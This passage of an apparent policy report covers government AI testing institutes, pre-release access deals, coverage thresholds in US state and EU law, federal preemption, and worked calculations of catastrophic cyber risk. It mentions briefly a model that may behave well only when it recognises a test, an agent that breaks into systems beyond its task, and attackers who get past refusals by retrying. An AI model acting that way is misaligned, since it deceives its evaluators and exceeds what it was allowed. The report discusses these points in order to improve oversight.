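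Whittlestone and Clark cited as a precedent a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted this kind of testing to be continuous. They thought governments should set the objectives and keep the core tools in-house, partly because the staff who do the measuring can then advise the rest of government. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new systems would surprise policymakers, who would respond with hurried and uninformed laws.

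Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test what an ordinary customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal work. Clark worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in that limit. This part of the proposal is now outdated, because such testing can't reach a model that a company uses only internally or offers to a few chosen partners. The institutes that governments have since built get much deeper access, but they concentrate on security risks and do less of the broad social measurement that Whittlestone and Clark wanted.

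### The British and American institutes

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Most documents from 2026 still call it CAISI.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan |
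| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
| Access | Unreleased models, if the company agrees | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, if the company agrees |
| Testing record | Several vulnerabilities credited to it in the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but no vulnerabilities credited to it in the same documents |
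| Link to decision-makers | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI | Staff report informally to a White House office |

The British AISI's budget is inferred from two comparisons with CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan in CAISI's funding and says AISI has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million.

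The number of evaluations is a poor measure of either body's work, because one evaluation might be an afternoon of multiple-choice questions and another a month of attacks by experts. Vulnerabilities that developers credit to the testers are more informative, since they show that the testers found something the developer thought worth reporting. They are still imperfect evidence, because developers write the documents that give the credit and CAISI may have reported some findings in secret.

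Money limits what CAISI can do. If the total cost of a technical employee is $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that suitable testers could easily earn more in industry. He suggested bringing them in for limited "tours of duty". This is a sensible way to compete for people who won't spend a whole career in government, but the institute would have to keep replacing them.

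### Access before release

Both institutes rely on agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so five large US developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among them.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified facilities. CAISI says developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test even if it's very good at hacking, and a determined user might get around the refusals.

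A second voluntary arrangement followed on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how it is meant to work:

1. Security and economic agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government to assess its model against that threshold.
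3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. PBS News reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

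The order is narrow and would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, said the order was meant only for models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. That standard would exclude most updates to existing models. But several small updates can add up to a large change, so officials would need to compare each model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model they tested.

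The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

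### From a test result to a decision

Access is only useful if the government has good tests. Developers should never have seen the tasks, because a model may have learned the answers to a public test during training. Testers also need to examine how a model reached its result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent asked to book a flight. Checking only that it booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake made along the way. Similarly, an agent in a security test might complete its task but break into a system it wasn't asked to touch.

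A minister can't do much with a test score alone. A useful note covers what the model did, how sure the testers are, who can use the model now, how soon others might have something similar, and what the minister has to decide and by when. It should also identify which facts come from the developer. If the testers can't estimate something, they should write that down, because a minister could easily mistake an omission for good news.

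Shared scientific assessments provide background for such notes. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives ministers in many countries the same account of the evidence, so they can spend their meetings discussing what to do. It is particularly useful to governments that have no testing institute. But it reviews published work, and the 2026 edition appeared in February, two months before Claude Mythos Preview. The advantage of Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment is that experts from Chinese companies and universities contributed alongside European experts. A government can use these reports to check whether its own testers hold unusual views, but it shouldn't expect the reports to include warnings about particular models.

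The last step is to rehearse. An exercise for officials can take one afternoon and needs no technical equipment. The organisers hand out messages in order, and after each one the participants must write down what they would do, who has the authority to do it and which missing fact they most need. For example:

- A developer reports that its unreleased model can break into company networks.
- The government's institute repeats the test, and the model succeeds in some attempts but not others.
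- The developer plans to give the model to 50 organisations next week, and no bank is among them.
- A newspaper has the story and will publish tomorrow.

The third message would expose a disclosure problem. CyberScoop notes that nondisclosure requirements apply to federal testing under the June order, so officials may know about a danger and be unsure whether they can tell a bank. It's much better to discover this in an exercise and change the agreement than to have lawyers argue about it during an emergency.

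Governments also need to share information and hold exercises across borders, since the British institute may learn something that American officials need, or the other way round. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh identify this cooperation as one of the clearest gaps in the countries they studied.

### Choices in building the capacity

The main advantage of voluntary access is speed, because CAISI could sign agreements without waiting for Congress. A cooperative developer can also help testers get the most out of its model. But a careless developer has the least reason to volunteer. OpenAI itself called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A legal right of access could avoid the drawbacks of a licence by letting the government test a model for a fixed period,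 after which the developer would be free to release it.

A law can establish an institute without giving it a right of access to companies' models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law. The bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but Transformer's account suggests that CAISI would keep doing roughly what it does now. Developers could still refuse to hand over a model. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

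Contractors can supply expertise that an institute lacks. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test it had developed with CAISI. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. This result is useful, and developers can't easily train on the questions because they are not public. But the partnership began in February 2025, so its first test took about 20 months. Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. It still seems right to divide the work as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, with contractors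 writing questions and the government deciding what to test, keeping the questions and running the most important tests.

Another reason to keep tests secret, besides the risk of helping attackers, is that developers could train their models to score well or badly on a published one. But the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that under the June order the government will share results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. Even the developer may therefore learn too little to fix the weaknesses a test finds. After the meeting with the Accord's signatories on 3 December, CNA reports, the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but the public can't judge it without some account of the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to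 publish the date, task type and overall result of each test, and to keep the tasks themselves secret.

The June order gives the decision on covered models to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. The NSA has secure facilities and staff who understand serious cyberattacks. But it also has an interest in finding flaws to use against other countries, which may conflict with telling companies to repair them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models and that government agencies keep the final decision.

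Britain combines the two kinds of expertise differently. AISI is a technical institute, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. This is probably the better arrangement for a government starting from nothing, because an intelligence agency is poorly placed to test for biological risks or loss of control, or to explain its findings in public.

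### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was the first real test of these arrangements for a dangerous new cyber capability. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic initially gave access to about 50 organisations and did not offer the model to the public.

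| Who | What they learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could find serious flaws in widely used software | Its own work with the model |
| About 50 organisations | What the model could do for them | Access from Anthropic |
| UK AISI | The model completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Its own test, with access from Anthropic |
| US banks | The model mattered for their security | A meeting that US officials convened |

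All of this happened in or shortly before April. Anthropic knew what the model could do before any government did, and everyone else found out because Anthropic decided to describe the model or let someone use it.

The British test provided evidence from outside Anthropic. This matters because a developer may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make a product sound powerful. AISI's result suggested that the danger was real, but also that the model often failed. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If the attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65% (95% confidence interval). Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow that range to between 21% and 40%.

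Even the rough figure is alarming for a bank, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. That estimate is too high for a well-defended bank, where staff may notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. It may be about right for a small company whose network nobody monitors.

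If Anthropic had said nothing, governments probably wouldn't have known about the model in April. No official could have bought access to it, so the testing that Whittlestone and Clark described would have missed it. Officials following the trend in earlier public models might have expected something like it, but they wouldn't have known that it existed. If Anthropic had reported the flaws to the software makers, an unusual number of fixes to operating systems and browsers might have raised suspicions. A partner organisation might also have told someone. Otherwise governments would have found out when Anthropic released the model more widely, when a rival built an equivalent, or when somebody used such a model in an attack.

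The United States had an agreement with Anthropic for early testing, but its relations with the company were terrible. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. To Anthropic's credit, the information still reached officials, but a government shouldn't depend on the goodwill of a company it is fighting in court.

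The administration's response resembles the hurried rule-making that Whittlestone and Clark had predicted. It considered mandatory review, then a voluntary scheme with 90 days of access, and signed the 30-day version less than two months after the month the model appeared. Acting within weeks was an achievement, but the order runs to fewer than 1,200 words, and CyberScoop found it vague about how much of the scheme would work. Officials who had rehearsed such a case might have written a better order in the same time.

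### Signs of failure

A company can withdraw access without announcing it, as Anthropic reportedly did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI before its launch. More often, a developer will probably reduce access by sending the model only a few days before release, supplying only the version with all its safeguards, or limiting how many tests the institute can run. An institute should therefore record the terms of access for every model, so that someone notices when they get worse.

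Turnover among CAISI's leaders is more worrying than losing staff to industry, which is normal when an agency hires good people for short periods. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director. Burns's removal may discourage other candidates who have worked at a developer.

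CAISI's part in the export controls of June 2026 shows how a technically strong institute can fail to influence a decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the company took them offline, and that its results had little effect on what happened. Citing Politico, it lists seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI. Closer contact with the White House might fix this. Some people told the Associated Press that the informal reporting arrangement could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics feared that political staff would soften or suppress its findings. In June, the administration had already stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, which gives some support to the critics' fear.

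The remaining failure, which is harder to see from outside, is that an institute can produce regular reports that mostly repeat the developer's own account in official language. The sign is that its conclusions never differ from the developer's. Private auditors don't solve this for a government, because a company can restrict what its auditors see and can dismiss them.

### A short test for auditors

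An auditor can learn a lot from the timeline of one important capability. Suppose a developer first measures it on 2 March and gives the government's institute access on 20 March, 30 days before releasing the model to partners on 19 April. The institute gets its first result on 30 March, and its staff brief the minister on 20 April. The government learns of the capability 28 days after the developer, and the minister learns of it 21 days after that, one day too late to influence the release.

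In this example, the institute took 10 days to test the model, and the note took three weeks to reach the minister. Hiring more testers would have helped less than letting the institute's director brief the minister directly. In another case, most of the delay might come before the institute gets access to the model, and the remedy would be a better access agreement or a legal right to test.

The auditor should then ask for four more things, covering the past year:

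- the share of new frontier models that the institute tested before release, including models from developers without an agreement;
- the findings that the developer had not already reported;
- the number of technical staff who left, and how long their posts stayed empty;
- a decision that a minister changed because of a test, or made in an exercise and then used to correct a procedure.

No single target suits every government, but any auditor should worry if ministers regularly get their briefings after a model's release, or if a year of the institute's testing produces no new findings and leads no minister to change a decision.

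## Deciding which companies and models the duties cover

A law that creates a right to test models, or any other duty on developers, has to specify which developers it covers. Too narrow a definition may leave out the company that builds the dangerous model, while too wide a definition makes small firms pay for reports on harmless models, which the regulator's few staff then have to read.

California's SB 53 lists criteria for choosing a definition. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Besides changes in the technology, the department must consider three criteria, and no existing test does well on all of them: whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

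### Four ways to draw the line

Training computation gives the most advance notice, because a company has to reserve chips months before a large training run and so knows roughly how many operations the run will take. New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California, 10^26 FLOP, and count later fine-tuning in the same way. The EU's AI Act uses a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, but a developer can contest the presumption.

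Verification is harder because the exact total is in the company's records. A company can also avoid the threshold through distillation, which means training a very large model, keeping it in-house and using its answers to train a much smaller one for sale. SB 53 would still cover the company because of the large model, but its requirement of a transparency report for each new frontier model might not apply to the small one. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act partly addressed this problem. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) and Mondaq, it had a second category for models derived from a frontier model, if they had similar abilities and cost more than $5 million in computing. New York dropped that category when it amended the act.

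A revenue threshold can spare companies that can't afford a compliance department. The three states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easy to check from accounts, at least for listed companies, and counting affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and few customers doesn't count as large, and a developer that first passes $500 million during 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028.

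New York originally covered companies whose computation costs exceeded $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That test would have covered a well-funded start-up with little revenue. The state replaced it with California's revenue test, which made the rules simpler for companies but left such start-ups out.

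Measured capability is closest to what legislators worry about, and President Trump's June order on cybersecurity uses a classified test of it. But nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone has tested it, and by then training is over and the company may already be using the model. A developer can also get a low score by testing the model without the right tools. Capability therefore works better as a backstop than as the only criterion. In the EU, for example, the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it is as capable as models above that threshold.

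The last option is to look at the company as a whole. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026, goes some way towards this. According to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would create two upper tiers, measured over the preceding 36 months:

- a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
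- a "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

Spending is a better sign than revenue of how close a company is to the frontier. A company-wide test also suits risks that don't come from a particular model, such as poor security or the use of AI to automate research. But companies would argue about which costs count as AI development, and a laboratory that found a much cheaper training method could stay below the spending threshold. The bill combines this approach with a model-based test, since a developer must also have trained, or started to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

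Any fixed threshold goes out of date, so it matters who can change it. California's department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would be useful if ordinary models start to pass 10^26 FLOP. Only a handful of models do so today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The power would not help if small models become dangerous. According to SB 53's findings, this may happen, and the state may then need another law. The EU's arrangement is better because the Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

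### Four invented companies

Suppose four companies offer models to customers in the EU and all three states, and all the enacted laws have taken full effect.

| Company | Training computation | Yearly revenue | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3×10^26 FLOP | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |
| Birch | 2×10^26 FLOP | $200 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, with lighter duties |
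| Cedar | 3×10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| Elm | 5×10^24 FLOP | Any | Basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |

Birch has to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the civil penalties for breaking California's publication and reporting rules apply to large developers, so Birch's duties may be hard to enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, Birch would move into the "large" tier if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

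Cedar earns ten times as much as Birch and could easily afford a safety team, yet none of the three states' laws covers it. If Cedar's model had a dangerous ability, only the EU's rules would apply.

Elm is the most awkward case. Its model matches last year's best models with one-sixtieth of the computation that Alder used. If those models could help a novice with a pathogen, Elm's probably can too, but Elm has the fewest duties of the four companies. The computation needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3×10^25 next year, 1.1×10^25 the year after and 3.7×10^24 in the third year, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

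A computation threshold therefore works well for finding the companies likely to reach a new ability first, but not for finding everyone who has it. Supporters can reply that the larger developers' reports will have given everyone a year's notice by the time Elm catches up. This is a fair defence for software flaws, which companies can repair in a year, but a much weaker one for biological weapons, because a year is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine. A legislature that uses a computation threshold should add a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

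### Three hard cases

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and a large frontier developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. If Birch kept its model for its own research, it would not have to publish a report or send the state those summaries. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, so training one in a New York data centre would be enough. The AI Act is weaker here because its main duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, and its recitals leave out models used for purely internal processes that aren't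 essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights.

Openly released models raise a different problem because anyone can modify them. Suppose Alder publishes its model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and a small firm uses 10^22 FLOP to remove the safeguards. The modified model is still a frontier model in California and New York because the count includes Alder's original training run. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP, and the small firm has used only a tiny fraction of that, so it has no duties. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, omits those words, so one could argue that it covers the firm. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider if its changes use more than a third of the original computation, a threshold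 of 10^26 FLOP in this case.

For most modified models, then, only the original developer has duties, and it can't take the weights back once it has released them, so it needs to consider beforehand what others could do with them. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

American state laws and EU rules cover foreign developers, but they have real force only over those that want American or European business. Crowell & Moring conclude that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. But a company in Shenzhen with no American staff, assets or paying customers could publish its weights and ignore a fine. New York couldn't enforce its law against the American website that hosts the model either, because companies that only host or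 build on other developers' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The EU requires foreign developers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, which at least gives officials someone to contact.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Status | Whom the rules cover | Dates |
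|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Duties since 2 August 2025 and enforcement powers since 2 August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California (SB 53) | In force | Above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Since 1 January 2026 |
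| New York (RAISE Act) | Enacted | Same tests as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Enacted | Same tests as California | Starts 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Australia | Proposed | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | No bill or start date |
| UK | No binding law specific to frontier models | None; AISI tests models by agreement | None |
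| China | In force for generative AI services, with no special tier for frontier models | Providers of services to the public in mainland China, whatever the computation | Since 15 August 2023 |
| US federal (FRONTIER Act) | Proposed | Above 10^26 FLOP, with two upper tiers based on revenue and AI spending | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027 but have another year before the duties on frameworks and audits begin. Because California already requires these developers to publish a framework, the extra year mainly delays the audits.

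Unlike the jurisdictions whose laws are already written, Australia has not yet decided which companies and models to cover. Its government announced on 10 November that it would legislate, the same day it released a review of how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists computation, capability and revenue among the tests the government could still adopt.

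### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides, or "preempts", state laws on the same subject, and the technology industry wants it to do so for AI. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that differing definitions create uncertainty and cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

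This argument is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for the frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and large developers in almost the same words, and none of the three laws covers small businesses that use someone else's model. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and only Illinois requires an outside audit, but a company can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point. CCIA has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that estimate is a weak guide to laws that bind a handful of developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of it is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA attributes to preemption on its own assumptions.

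Republicans disagree about preemption among themselves as well as with Democrats. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that states can test different approaches and that a three-year freeze on their laws would be far too long for AI. His bill used the 10^26 FLOP and $500 million tests. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring it back.

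Supporters of preemption have tried several routes:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. But only Congress can preempt state law, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) points out, so the order left the laws in place.
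- In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI systems for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
- In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

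The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. This could leave a gap, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish the framework that federal law required, and the states' requirements might lapse before then. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked for state laws to stay until their federal replacements are ready, which seems a minimum condition for any override.

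The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining over the bill. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her 19 November outline replaces the override with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal law would then override only weaker state laws.

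A federal floor, which lets states adopt more protective rules, is the better design while nobody knows which rules work, but courts need a way to decide which rules are more protective. A state might set a shorter deadline for incident reports than the federal law does but leave out the audits it requires. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could strike down the state's deadline along with the rest. The final text of the federal law should require courts to compare the laws duty by duty, so that the deadline would survive.

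Passing a strong bill will still be difficult. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that it needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. If every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need four Republican senators to pass, but 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto from a president who opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin thinks passing the bill is probably achievable and overriding a veto pretty hard at present levels of concern. One alternative is to attach AI provisions to a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.

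Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. States can pass their own laws without waiting for Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. For at least the first months of 2027, US developers' binding duties on catastrophic risk will probably come from state law.

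## Requiring companies to assess catastrophic risk

When a law covers a developer, the company has to work out how much danger its model adds and whether that is too much. Airlines and nuclear plants have long had methods for this, and the main steps carry over to AI:

1. List the ways the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Test the capabilities each of them would require.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be without safeguards.
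4. Judge how much of that harm the safeguards would prevent.
5. Compare the remaining risk with a limit the company stated beforehand.
6. Decide whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop.
7. Reassess when the model or its use changes.

A good list of risks describes sequences of events, such as "a criminal group uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and locks the records of 200 hospitals". Testers can't work out what to test from a topic such as "cyberattacks" alone. No list will include every danger, so a company can also look for unknown risks by asking experts to explore the model without a script. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues for the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers. Most came close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

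Capability tests should give the model the tools an attacker would have and remove its refusals, because the company first needs to know what harm would be possible without safeguards. It can then examine the safeguards. Some, such as filters and monitoring, prevent misuse by customers, and others prevent theft or escape of the model. A filter on the public service does nothing once a spy has copied the weights, so a company that relies on its filter also has to estimate the chance of theft.

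If these measures fall short, or nobody can tell whether they do, the company can offer a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company might argue that the model cannot do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The last claim is the hardest to support, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

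The limit in step 5 is the company's risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Companies can't measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, so Stelling and colleagues want them to translate their risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. For example, if a model completes more than two of ten simulated network attacks, its safeguards must stop 95% of expert attempts to misuse it. If the company can't reach 95%, it should pause until it can. The company also has to explain how the pair keeps the risk below its tolerance, so that outsiders can tell why it chose 95% and not 80%.

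A company may need to reassess a model that hasn't changed, because customers might connect it to new tools or someone might publish a way to get past its refusals.

### A worked cyber case

Suppose that 50 groups a year could attempt a cyberattack that would do more than $1 billion in damage, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. The expected number of disasters is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. With the model and no safeguards, each group's chance is 0.5%, which raises the expected number to 0.25 a year, or one every four years. The model therefore adds 0.20 expected disasters a year.

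The company has said it will tolerate an increase of 0.01 disasters a year, or one extra disaster a century. Its safeguards must therefore stop 0.19 of the added 0.20, or 95%. If the model raised each group's chance only to 0.2%, it would add 0.05 disasters a year, and the safeguards would need to stop 80% of them.

Suppose N attackers each have a chance p₀ of succeeding without help and p₁ with it, and L is the limit on the expected number of additional successful attacks. The share of attackers that the safeguards must stop is then 1 − L / (N × (p₁ − p₀)). The table changes one input at a time.

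| Change to the case | Disasters added per year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 95% |
| Aided chance of 0.2% | 0.05 | 80% |
| Aided chance of 1% | 0.45 | 97.8% |
| 10 attackers | 0.04 | 75% |
| 500 attackers | 2.00 | 99.5% |
| Limit of 0.05 a year | 0.20 | 75% |
| Limit of 0.001 a year | 0.20 | 99.5% |

Preventing 95% of the added risk leaves a twentieth of it, ten times as much as preventing 99.5% would leave.

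Nobody knows these inputs well. An intelligence agency may have some idea how many groups could carry out such an attack, but a company usually doesn't. Billion-dollar cyberattacks are too rare for anyone to tell whether the unaided chance is 0.1% or 0.03%. A test can show that the model helps an expert find flaws faster, but turning that into a probability of disaster takes judgement. Suppose two honest teams look at the same test results, and one estimates an aided chance of 0.2% and the other 0.5%. If the safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, the first team estimates 0.005 extra disasters a year and approves the model. The second estimates 0.02, twice the limit, and rejects it.

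The case also assumes that the model creates no new attackers. If the model raised the annual chance of causing a disaster from zero to 0.1% for each of 200 unskilled groups, it would add an expected 0.20 disasters a year, and the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of the total.

Testing the safeguards can still leave considerable uncertainty about the risk. Suppose 100 experts try to get help from the protected model and the safeguards stop 95 of them. The true rate could be from about 89% to 98% (95% confidence interval), which leaves between 0.003 and 0.023 extra disasters a year. The limit of 0.01 is inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether the model passes. To show with the same confidence that the safeguards stop at least 99.5% of experts, the company would need to test hundreds of attempts and have the safeguards stop every one.

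Testers also have to measure how likely an attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts, because safeguards that block 95% of individual harmful requests can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If an attacker makes 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The limit itself doesn't account for how severe each disaster is. An extra 0.01 disasters a year means average losses of $20 million a year if each one causes $2 billion in damage, but $500 million a year if each causes $50 billion.

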